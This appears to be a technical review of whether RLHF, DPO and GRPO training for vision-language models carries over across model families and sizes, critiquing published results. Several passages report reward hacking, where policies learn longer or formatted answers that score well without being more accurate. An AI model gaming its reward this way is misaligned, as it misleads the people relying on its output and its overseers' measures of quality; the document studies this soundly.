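# Do RLHF Pipelines for Multimodal Models Transfer Across Model Families, Architectures and Sizes?

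## What a multimodal RLHF pipeline is and what it would mean for it to transfer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will pick, and those predictions serve as the reward for training the first model. Researchers developed the method on text-only language models and later applied it to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text.

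Papers on RLHF for VLMs often call a method general or robust after trying it on one or two models. Such tests don't establish whether it would also help a model from another developer, or one ten times larger, because the method has many parts and a change of model can disrupt any of them.

### The parts of a vision-language model

*A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yin, Fu et al., 2023) divides a typical VLM into three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a connector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for input words, and the language model writes the answer. The parts differ greatly in size. In Qwen-VL, an early VLM from Alibaba, the language model has 7.7 billion parameters, the encoder 1.9 billion and the connector about 0.08 billion, less than 1% of the total.

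Designs differ in how the image gets into the language model. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, the converted image vectors sit in the context like the embedding of any other token. Flamingo, an older design, has extra layers inside the language model that attend to the image. Qwen3-VL adds features from three depths of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model. The parts can also change together within one model family, meaning models from one developer that share a design and training data. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the 2B and 4B models use an encoder with 300 million parameters and the larger models use one with 400 million by default, so comparing the 4B model with the 8B model also means comparing different encoders.

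Developers build a VLM in stages, and in some stages they freeze parts of the model (hold their weights fixed). The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual order, in which developers first train the connector to join a frozen encoder and language model, then update everything during instruction tuning. The Qwen team trained only the connector of Qwen3-VL on 67 billion tokens before unfreezing the whole model for about a trillion more. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports an exception, joining a 400-million-parameter encoder to a frozen 743-billion-parameter language model by training a connector of just 50 million parameters.

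Whether to freeze the vision encoder is less settled once reinforcement learning begins. *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning* (2025) tried both options on two 38B models from the InternVL family, with a reward for correct answers and good image descriptions, and got better average scores with the encoder frozen. The paper suggests that long reasoning traces may disturb the link between vision and language. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) reports that preference training of the whole model improved the encoder, with recall on a segmentation test 1.08 percentage points higher than after supervised fine-tuning. The two results don't contradict each other, since they measure different things under different training. But they do make freezing part of the method, so a lab that copies a procedure but unfreezes the encoder has run a different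 one.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

The multimodal pipeline starts with LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun, Shen and colleagues built on an open VLM called LLaVA (*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, 2023). *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls LLaVA-RLHF's algorithm the first for multimodal RLHF. Sun, Shen and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Crowdworkers then compared 10,000 pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model, at a cost of $3,000. They were told to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations (statements that the image does not support) and to judge helpfulness only if the two answers tied.

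The reward model comes next. It has the same architecture as the VLM, except that it outputs one number, a score for the whole answer. It learns from the comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the probability that people prefer one answer to the gap between the two scores. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(I,x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(I,x,y_w) - r_\theta(I,x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

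Here $I$ is the image, $x$ is the question, $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the other answer. $D$ is the set of comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $r_\theta$ is the score from a reward model with weights $\theta$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between the two answers' scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Because the loss depends only on this gap, adding five points to every score doesn't change it, so the raw scores of two reward models are not comparable.

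In the last stage the fine-tuned VLM becomes the policy, the model that reinforcement learning trains. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(I,x)\sim D',\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid I,x)}\big[r_\theta(I,x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(I,x)\sim D'}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid I,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid I,x)\big)\big]$$

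$D'$ is the set of training images and questions, $\pi$ is the policy, and $y$ is an answer sampled from it. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of the model frozen before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized (Sun and colleagues used 0.1). The backbone, meaning the pretrained model to which a lab applies a training method, affects this formula through both the reference and the answers that the reward model scores. A new backbone therefore changes the optimization problem even though the formula stays the same.

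Most algorithms for this stage need an advantage, a number for how much better an answer did than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Sun and colleagues used, trains an extra value model to supply the expectation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples $G$ answers to the same question and compares them with one another:

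$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and std the standard deviation within the group. Say a model answers a question eight times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two answers are right. The right ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every numerator is zero and the reward gives no push in any direction. (The denominator is zero as well, which is why *OR Else* (2026) writes the formula with a small positive floor under it.) So the amount a model can learn from a set of questions depends on how often it already gets them right.

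Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does away with both the reward model and the sampling. Its derivation starts from the fact that the KL-regularized objective has an exact solution, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. For a reward $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid I,x) = \frac{1}{Z(I,x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid I,x)\,\exp\!\big(r(I,x,y)/\beta\big)$$

with $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities for each question sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. In the Bradley–Terry loss only the gap between two answers to the same question matters, so the $Z$ terms cancel. What remains contains no reward model at all:

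$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(I,x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid I,x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid I,x)}\right)\right]$$

with $\phi$ the weights of the policy. The loss falls when the policy makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the reference, than the rejected one. This has become a very common objective for VLMs. Yu and colleagues list fifteen multimodal methods that use it unchanged.

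Early experiments with LLaVA-RLHF showed reward hacking, in which the reward score rises but the quality people care about does not. The policy drifted towards longer answers, which scored well without containing fewer hallucinations. To counter this, Sun and colleagues gave the reward model human-written captions of the image, and added a length penalty and a term for correctness on questions with known answers. On LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations, the full method raised the 7B model from 86.3 to 94.1 and the 13B model from 85.2 to 95.6.

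Other results are weaker. On the team's own hallucination benchmark of 96 questions, the average grade rose at both sizes, but the share of answers with a hallucination did not fall (67% to 68% at 7B, 55% to 57% at 13B). On MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general ability, the 7B model fell from 52.1 to 51.4 while the 13B model rose from 57.5 to 60.1. The team took the MMBench results as a reason to expect that RLHF would not damage larger models. Two sizes are weak evidence for that, particularly as the 13B model also used higher-resolution images.

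### Three sources of reward

Most of the training methods discussed here get their signal in one of three ways, which *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes. RLHF in the strict sense uses a learned reward model. Training with verifiable rewards replaces that model with a check against a known answer. The reward is 1 if the result of a sum matches or a predicted region overlaps the true one closely enough, and 0 otherwise. Offline preference training, of which DPO is the main example, uses a fixed set of comparisons, and the policy generates no responses during training. According to *CAMEL* (2026), the offline approach is appealing because online reinforcement learning is resource-intensive and sensitive to settings.

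Much of the evidence about different model families comes from verifiable rewards, so it doesn't test whether the learned reward model used in RLHF transfers. A learned reward model is an approximation, fitted to answers from particular models. A policy on another backbone makes different mistakes and writes in a different style, and the reward model may score its answers wrongly. An answer check doesn't have this weakness, because a correct sum is correct whichever model wrote it. If a method with verifiable rewards works on five families, that shows only that the algorithm and the questions suit those families.

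The inference also fails in the other direction. A learned reward model can still rank eight bad answers from a weak backbone, which gives GRPO a training signal, whereas a pass-or-fail check scores all eight zero and gives it none.

Offline training has its own weak point, because models other than the one being trained may have written the answers. Yu and colleagues describe how the developers of Silkie, a VLM trained with DPO, had twelve models write the answers and GPT-4V judge them. Some backbones would plausibly write similar answers and others almost never would, so the same comparisons can fit one backbone well and another badly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, left open how DPO policies generalize to unfamiliar inputs compared with policies trained on an explicit reward.

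Real systems mix these signals. One reinforcement learning stage of Qwen3-VL combines rule-based checks with scores from other Qwen models, which compare each answer with a reference answer. LLaVA-RLHF also mixed signals, since its reward included a correctness term. The Qwen3-VL report states that the team's algorithm, SAPO, improves results consistently across model sizes and architectures. That claim is about training on tasks that rules or code can check, so it isn't evidence about learned rewards.

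### What "transfer" can mean

Suppose a lab collects 20,000 comparisons of answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote to questions about images. It trains a reward model on these comparisons, uses the reward model to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, finds fewer hallucinations and writes in the abstract that "our method generalizes." A robustness claim states that a result holds under a named change, and the lab has not yet named one. It could mean any of the following, where InternVL stands for "another family".

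| What the claim could mean | What the lab keeps | What the lab does next | Comparison that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe transfer: the whole procedure, run again, helps again | The written procedure | Collects comparisons of InternVL's own answers, trains a new reward model, trains InternVL | InternVL before and after |
| Reward-model reuse: the trained reward model can train a different policy | The reward model | Trains InternVL against it, with no new comparisons | InternVL before and after, and InternVL trained against a reward model of its own |
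| Reuse of preference data: the comparisons are useful for another backbone | The 20,000 comparisons | Trains a new InternVL-based reward model on them, or runs DPO on InternVL | InternVL before and after, and InternVL trained on comparisons of its own answers |
| Transfer between modalities: training on one kind of input helps with another | The trained Qwen model | Tests it on video, with no video in the preference training | Video scores before and after, and the scores of a model whose preference training used video |

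In a fifth sense, the easiest to satisfy, transfer means that the trained Qwen model also does better on image benchmarks outside its training data. This is useful to know, but it involves only one backbone, so it doesn't support any claim about others.

Whether a recipe has transferred depends on what counts as the recipe. For Qwen3-VL, the team filtered the questions separately for each model it trained, dropping those the model already answered correctly more than 90% of the time. The rule was the same throughout, but the remaining questions could differ from model to model. The best settings can also differ. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that one small InternVL model did better without a loss term that their recipe normally includes. A recipe that works on a new family only after fresh tuning may still be good, but that is a weaker result than working with the old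 settings, so readers need to know whether the lab retuned it.

Testing whether a reward model can be reused requires human judgements or independent benchmarks, because the reward rises both when the policy improves and when it learns to exploit the reward model. How closely the two models are related also matters, since they may share part of their lineage, the chain of checkpoints behind each. LLaVA-RLHF, an early example with closely related models, used a reward model built from the 13B model to train both the 7B and 13B policies. Even with these models, the effect of changing the reward model depended on the benchmark. When Sun and colleagues replaced a 7B reward model with the 13B one and kept the 7B policy, in a comparison without the added captions, the LLaVA-Bench score rose from 87.8 to 93.4 but the MMBench score fell from 50.8 to 48.9.

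Papers sometimes state which kind of transfer they mean. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), on reward models for image generators, calls its approach general-purpose and explains that it means a reusable way of building reward models, which is a claim of recipe transfer. In a separate, narrower test of reuse, a reward model trained on one version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 also worked for training a larger version. The paper limits that finding to generators with the same internal image representation.

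Preference data may fail on a new backbone even though the comparisons are sound, because they concern mistakes that the new model doesn't make. The table therefore includes an extra arm that uses comparisons of InternVL's own answers. Without it, it would be unclear whether a poor result came from the data or from a backbone that benefits little from preference training.

A model can answer some questions about an image from the text alone, so a gain on those questions is not evidence that it uses the image better. The Qwen team encountered this problem while preparing supervised training data, and removed every visual mathematics problem that one of its models could solve without the picture. A benchmark for transfer from text to images also needs to exclude questions that a model can answer without the image.

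## Why the same reward can help one starting model and not another

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model writes, so what a model gains from a reward depends on the answers it gives before training. Some of this dependence follows from the training objective alone, whatever the model's family or size.

### What the objective allows

Take a single image and question, so that both can drop out of the notation. The KL-regularized objective for a policy $\pi$ is then

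$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The derivation of DPO relied on the fact that the best policy is $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)/Z$. To see why, substitute the matching expression for the reward, $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$, into the objective, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

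$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Under $\pi^*$, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, so an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 otherwise, with $\beta = 0.5$. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a good answer by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. A model that starts with 40% good answers has odds of 0.67, which become 4.9, so it ends at about 83%. A model that starts at 1% ends at about 7%. Both have reached the best policy available to them, but the first gained 43 percentage points and the second gained 6. A model that starts at 95% also gains little, ending at about 99%. The largest gain, 46 points, comes from starting at about 27%. Unequal gains on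 two backbones therefore do not prove that a recipe failed to transfer.

The contrast depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is about 22,000, and even the model that starts at 1% ends above 99%. Some labs drop the penalty, as in the GRPO training of Qwen3.5-4B, a small VLM, in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026). The formula then no longer applies, because any policy that gives only top-scoring answers is optimal. With a weak penalty or none, whether training reaches an optimum matters more than where the optimum lies.

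Real runs can stop well short of the closed-form optimum. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, trained a 1.7B text model against learned reward models. In one experiment they made the reward model give higher scores to headers, bold type and lists, and varied $\beta$ between 0.0025 and 0.01. Over the first 30 steps, $\beta$ made almost no difference to how fast the policy's use of this formatting grew. Its use later levelled off, at a higher level for smaller $\beta$, but the effect of $\beta$ was only about half as strong as the closed form implies.

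In the early phase, a feature's use changed roughly in proportion to its covariance with the change in reward, measured across answers to the same prompt. The same approximation applies to a right-or-wrong reward. If $p$ is the chance of a right answer, the covariance between being right and the reward is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 for the model at 40% and 0.0099 for the one at 1%, so the stronger model's success rate should initially rise about 24 times as fast. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the reward, which would reduce the ratio to about five if the groups were very large.

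### Groups with nothing to compare

In practice the groups are small, and many contain only right answers or only wrong ones, which give GRPO no reward signal. With $G$ independent answers, the chance that a group contains both kinds is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain which visual tasks a model can learn from. With $G = 8$, the formula gives about 98% for the model that starts at 40% and 8% for the one that starts at 1%.

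| Good answers at the start | At the optimum, $\beta = 0.5$ | At the optimum, $\beta = 0.1$ | Groups of eight with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 96% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7% | over 99% | 8% |
| 40% | 83% | over 99% | 98% |
| 95% | 99% | over 99% | 34% |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the four models would all end up close together if training ran to the optimum, but the weakest would get a usable group (one with both right and wrong answers) on fewer than one in a hundred questions. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the success rate below which most groups carry no gradient. For groups of eight, that rate is about 8.3%. Larger groups help. With 64 answers per question, the model with a 1% success rate gets a usable group 47% of the time, but each question takes eight times as much compute.

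A starting model can also be too strong for its training questions. *SCOPD* (2026) describes a VLM trained with GRPO on groups of four answers per prompt, with another language model judging them. Before training, the model got all four answers right on over half of the prompts, and only about a third of the groups contained both right and wrong answers. Accuracy was unchanged after 2,500 training steps. Strong models also run out of useful questions as they improve. In *VL-Rethinker* (2025), which used a right-or-wrong reward, the share of questions that gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B any training signal fell from about 40% to below 20% within 256 steps. *Skywork R1V2* (2025) reports a fall from about 60% to under 40% for another multimodal model.

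Two backbones with the same average accuracy can respond very differently to the same training set. A model that always solves 40% of the questions and never solves the rest has the same benchmark score as one with a 40% chance on each, but only the second can produce a mixed group, with both right and wrong answers to the same question.

*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that learned reward models rarely produce such ties. But the scores they give a policy's answers can still be too close together to be of much use.

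### Reward variance

Labs usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that accuracy alone isn't enough. Reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers sampled from the policy, also matters. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two such answers. A reward model that gives 0.51 to every good answer and 0.50 to every bad one ranks them perfectly, but its reward variance is tiny.

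Their main theorem puts a lower bound on how long training takes to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound scales as the reward variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance a thousandfold makes the bound ten times longer. It holds for both the true reward and the learned one. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant would raise the variance, but it would also amplify the noise in gradients estimated from a few samples, and in preliminary experiments the scaling didn't change the pattern.

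Variance also depends on the policy, and the paper proves that two policies with the same average quality at the start can therefore learn at very different speeds from the same reward model. Suppose a one-sentence caption and a bulleted list describe a photo equally well, but one reward model gives a high score only to the sentence and another only to the list. A policy that often writes the sentence and almost never the list learns quickly from the first reward model and extremely slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy with the opposite habit. The proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer.

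Razin and colleagues trained text models with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They measured true reward with a strong public reward model, used in place of human judgement. When they trained Pythia-2.8B against several reward models, one with perfect rankings but artificially shrunken gaps between scores raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. The evidence for variance alone is weaker than this makes it look, because its correlation fell to between 0.26 and 0.41 in repeats with a 1B model.

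The team then trained several starting models against four public reward models. Of the four, RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the largest gain in true reward for a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and the smallest for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, although the two starting models share a base and differ only in their later training. Its advantage on the fine-tuned Llama depended partly on the algorithm, since all four reward models did about equally well there with GRPO. High variance also didn't help without accuracy. RM-Gemma-2B induced the highest variance on every starting model and produced the largest rise in its own score, but the true reward didn't rise to match.

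A later paper from the same group, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), suggests that no simple score is enough to choose a reward model. The group trained four text models from three families against 13 reward models, chosen for their spread of scores on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The correlation between accuracy and the true gain was below 0.4, even for versions of accuracy adjusted for the policy, and was negative in some settings.

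Unlike training, best-of-N sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks answers, because it samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. A reward model that does well in a best-of-N test on a new backbone may therefore still be a poor choice for training that backbone.

### Coverage and partial credit

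Coverage is the probability that the starting model gives to good answers. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested its effect directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by training text models to produce one particular movie quote. They first fine-tuned some copies of each model to produce the quote more often and others to avoid it. They then trained all of them with a sparse reward, given only for the complete quote and reduced by a penalty for extra words.

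| Starting model | Quote rate before, unmodified | After sparse reward | Quote rate before, raised by fine-tuning | After sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The copies trained to avoid the quote stayed at zero. Size did not make up for a lack of coverage, since the largest unmodified model learned nothing while one with about a fifth as many parameters made some progress.

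A dense reward, which gives partial credit, helped some starting models. Clay and colleagues scored each output by its edit distance from the quote, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. Failed attempts then received different scores, so the model could learn from them before its first success. Qwen3-1.7B rose to 49% instead of 10%. On a competition mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.9%. It reached 10% with a right-or-wrong check and 92% when a language model also gave credit for five intermediate steps.

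The paper concludes that sparse rewards confine a model to what it can already do and that dense, accurate ones can teach it new behaviour. The claim about sparse rewards fits the theory, but the claim about dense rewards needs qualifying, because the successes came from models that started with a low but measurable success rate. The dense reward did not help Qwen3-8B, which had never produced the quote in 10,000 samples, and it raised Qwen2-1.5B's success rate only to 7%. The starting rate doesn't fully explain the results either. Qwen2-7B mastered the quote from a starting rate of 3.5% with a sparse reward, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stalled on the mathematics problem from a similar rate.

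Partial credit can also trap a policy on mediocre answers. Shang and colleagues prove that when these are much likelier than excellent ones at the start, training can concentrate probability on them for an arbitrarily long time. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting constraints. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only that one, whereas rewarding only answers that met both could teach both. The mathematics experiment contains a likely example. The copy that had been steered away from the right answer reached an average reward of about 0.6, the most a wrong answer can score, without ever solving the problem. Whether a dense reward helps therefore also depends on the backbone, including how often it gives partly right answers compared with fully right ones.

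### Answers in another model's style

A learned reward model may also score another backbone's answers incorrectly, because any feature that tends to accompany the preferred answer in its training comparisons can lower its loss. Suppose that longer captions were usually more accurate in comparisons of Qwen's captions. The reward model may then learn to favour length. If another backbone's longer captions are the ones with invented objects, rewarding length would encourage hallucination. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general statistical point that good predictions on one distribution of answers do not guarantee good predictions on a shifted one.

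Style affects reward models' scores. When Wang and colleagues removed only the headers, bold type and list markers from thousands of answers, their reward model's score fell by about half a standard deviation. Training responds only to differences in score between answers to the same question, so the harmful features are those that vary from one answer to the next. A habit that all of a policy's answers share does little harm because it moves every score by the same amount.

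Razin and colleagues trained one reward model on pairs of Pythia-2.8B's own answers and another on pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers.

| Reward model trained on | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Reward variance for Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| UltraFeedback answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

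The reward model that looks better on the public data is worse on the policy it has to train, separating that policy's answers only half as well. However, Shang and colleagues show that wrong scores have a negligible effect if the starting policy rarely gives the answers they apply to. The same scoring errors can therefore be harmless for the model a lab used to develop its reward model but harmful for a new backbone that gives such answers all the time.

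### Predictions for families and sizes

These formulas contain the probabilities and scores of a model's answers, but not its family or number of parameters. For training with right-or-wrong rewards, a model's success rates on the individual training questions should therefore forecast the gain better than its family name does. A lab can measure these rates by sampling a few answers to each question. Choosing questions to suit each model should also remove part of the difference between families. A gain on one family may also have little to do with what the reward measures, since Clay and colleagues raised a Qwen model's mathematics scores with random rewards.

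Larger models usually succeed more often, so they should gain more than small ones on hard questions and less on easy ones. On a single training set, gains could therefore rise or fall with model size. Reusing a learned reward model should help less as the new policy's answers grow less like those in the comparisons used to train it, and adding comparisons of the new policy's answers should restore some of the benefit.

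The size of these effects in VLMs has to be measured by experiment. The reward-variance and sandbox results come from text models of 8B parameters or fewer. The formulas also treat each question separately, but a network shares its weights across questions, so training on one can improve or worsen the answers to another. In addition, $p$ counts right answers regardless of how the model reached them. If a backbone's vision encoder can't resolve the small print on a label, the model's occasional right answers about that print are guesses, and the reward reinforces them just as it would a correct reading.

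## The same recipe run on different model families

The most direct way to test whether a training recipe transfers is to rerun it on a model from another family. Few published reruns on VLMs use RLHF in the strict sense, in which a learned reward model scores the policy's own answers during training. Most either train offline on a fixed set of comparisons or use a program to check answers and assign rewards.

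### One set of human comparisons, three backbones

*MM-RLHF* is an unusually large project built on human judgements. Zhang and colleagues sampled about 30,000 questions, covering images, video and safety, from a pool of more than 10 million. Large models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-OV-72B, answered them. Over two months, more than 50 annotators scored the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and ranked them. If all the answers to a question were equally poor, an annotator wrote a correct one, and if all were equally good, an annotator added deliberate errors to one. The rankings yielded over 120,000 comparison pairs.

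The team used these pairs to train LLaVA-OV-7B into a reward model that writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. The annotators' comments were too terse to be good training targets, so GPT-4o expanded them. On 170 test pairs from the same dataset, the reward model picked the preferred answer 85% of the time, compared with 75% for a version without critiques and 74% for GPT-4o. On VL-RewardBench, which other researchers built, the paper's table gives 50.2% for the reward model and 62.4% for GPT-4o, although the paper describes its results as comparable to or better than GPT-4o's on both benchmarks. *Learning What Matters* (2026) lists two other 7B reward models at 66% and 73% on VL-RewardBench.

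The policy itself trains by DPO, and the reward model only adjusts how much each pair counts. Ordinary DPO uses one fixed value of $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues replace it with

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\big(1 + w\,(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the gap between the reward model's scores for the preferred and the rejected answer. With their defaults ($\beta_0 = 0.1$, $w = k = 0.5$), $\beta$ runs from 0.1 for a pair with no gap to just under 0.15 for a pair with a very wide one. At the start of training, a pair's effect on the weights is proportional to $\beta$, so a clear-cut pair counts up to one and a half times as much as a close one. This is offline preference training on human comparisons.

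Zhang and colleagues applied the method to LLaVA-OV-0.5B, LLaVA-OV-7B and one model from a different family, InternVL2-1B. All three were trained on the same comparisons of other models' answers, so this tests the reuse of preference data rather than recipe transfer. The test also reuses a reward model built from one of the LLaVA-OV backbones.

Outside the safety tests, training improved most scores for all three backbones. Of the 39 scores the paper reports for each, 33 improved for InternVL2-1B, 35 for LLaVA-OV-0.5B and 33 for LLaVA-OV-7B. Many of the changes are smaller than one point and several scores come from the same benchmark, so each score alone is weak evidence. Still, improvements in 101 of 117 scores would be hard to explain by chance.

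According to the paper's text, training cut unsafe behaviour by at least 50% and raised win rates by at least 50% on WildVision, which compares models' replies head to head. The paper's tables support both claims for LLaVA-OV-7B but neither claim for the other two backbones.

| Backbone | Unsafe behaviour, printed average (%) | Relative fall | WildVision win rate (%) | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
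| InternVL2-1B | 46.6 → 38.9 | 17% | 41.8 → 49.0 | 17% |
| LLaVA-OV-0.5B | 65.4 → 47.1 | 28% | 12.6 → 14.6 | 16% |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 40.2 → 13.9 | 65% | 15.2 → 37.2 | 145% |

The introduction gives an average reduction in unsafe behaviour of 57%, but the three reductions in the table average 37%. The text also reports that conversation scores rise by more than 10% on average. The mean relative gain across the seven conversation scores is about 7% for InternVL2-1B, 6% for LLaVA-OV-0.5B and 29% for LLaVA-OV-7B, so the overall average again depends on the largest model.

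Some of the printed averages are also wrong. For InternVL2-1B, the printed average on the six unsafe-behaviour tests after training is 38.9%, but the individual scores average 32.1%, which would make the fall 31%. On the five tests where a higher score is safer, the model's printed average rises from 31.9% to 41.3%, but the individual scores give a rise from 58.8% to 61.3%. The corrections make InternVL2-1B's improvement look larger on the first measure and much smaller on the second, but neither brings it near 50%.

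One of the six tests, which pairs a harmless image with a harmful instruction, accounts for 71% of InternVL's total improvement. On that test, the share of harmful instructions InternVL failed to refuse fell from 89.0% to 27.1%. The test comes from VLGuard, which also supplied much of the safety training data, so InternVL may have learned to refuse requests like those it was trained on. LLaVA-OV-0.5B's largest drop, from 72.2% to 38.9%, was on another of the six tests. That test has only 18 prompts, so the drop is a change of six prompts.

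The gains also differ between model families. InternVL2-1B rose by 13 points on the Chinese version of MMBench, while neither LLaVA-OV model gained as much as one point. Both LLaVA-OV models got worse on all three tests with real-world, often high-resolution images, while InternVL2-1B improved on two of them. But LLaVA-OV-0.5B's relative gain on WildVision was much closer to InternVL2-1B's than to the larger LLaVA-OV model's. Family and size may each matter for different outcomes, but three backbones are too few to separate their effects.

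Zhang and colleagues write that the gains in conversation and safety came "without requiring hyperparameter tuning", but they also describe a grid search over five weights for a supervised loss term, from 0 to 1, and five learning rates, from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$, or 25 combinations if they tried them all. The only setting they name as needing no tuning is $\beta_0$. InternVL2-1B did better without the supervised term, and they conclude that differences in pretraining make tailored settings necessary. The data therefore transferred to InternVL with the help of a search for suitable settings. They compare their weighted DPO with ordinary DPO only on LLaVA-OV-7B, so the contribution of the weighting on InternVL is unknown.

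A later version appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025. In the earlier abstract, Zhang and colleagues reported a 19.5% increase in conversational ability and a 60% improvement in safety for LLaVA-OV-7B. They dropped both figures from the later abstract and named no backbone there, but still described the improvements as "significant and consistent".

### A method with verifiable rewards on four backbones

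Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger cross-family comparison in *Residual Visual Credit Optimization*. Their method, RVCO, trains on 38,870 questions with verifiable rewards.

GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage. In a geometry problem, though, the step that reads a length off the diagram depends on the image, and the word "therefore" mostly doesn't. RVCO gives more weight to the tokens that depend on the image. It takes an answer the policy has already written, hides each patch of the image with probability 0.5, and measures how the log-probability of each token changes. Call that change $\Delta_t$ for token $t$. The method turns it into a measure of dependence,

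$$d_t = e^{\Delta_t} - \Delta_t - 1$$

which is 0 if hiding the patches makes no difference, about 0.19 if it halves the token's probability and about 1.4 if it cuts it to a tenth.

RVCO then ranks the tokens within the answer and gives each a number $g_t$ between 0 and 1, higher for tokens that depend more on the image. The numbers add up to a fixed budget $m$, which is 40% of the answer's length $T$. A last step guarantees every token some weight:

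$$w_t = \frac{m\,\big[b + (1-b)\,g_t\big]}{bT + (1-b)\,m}$$

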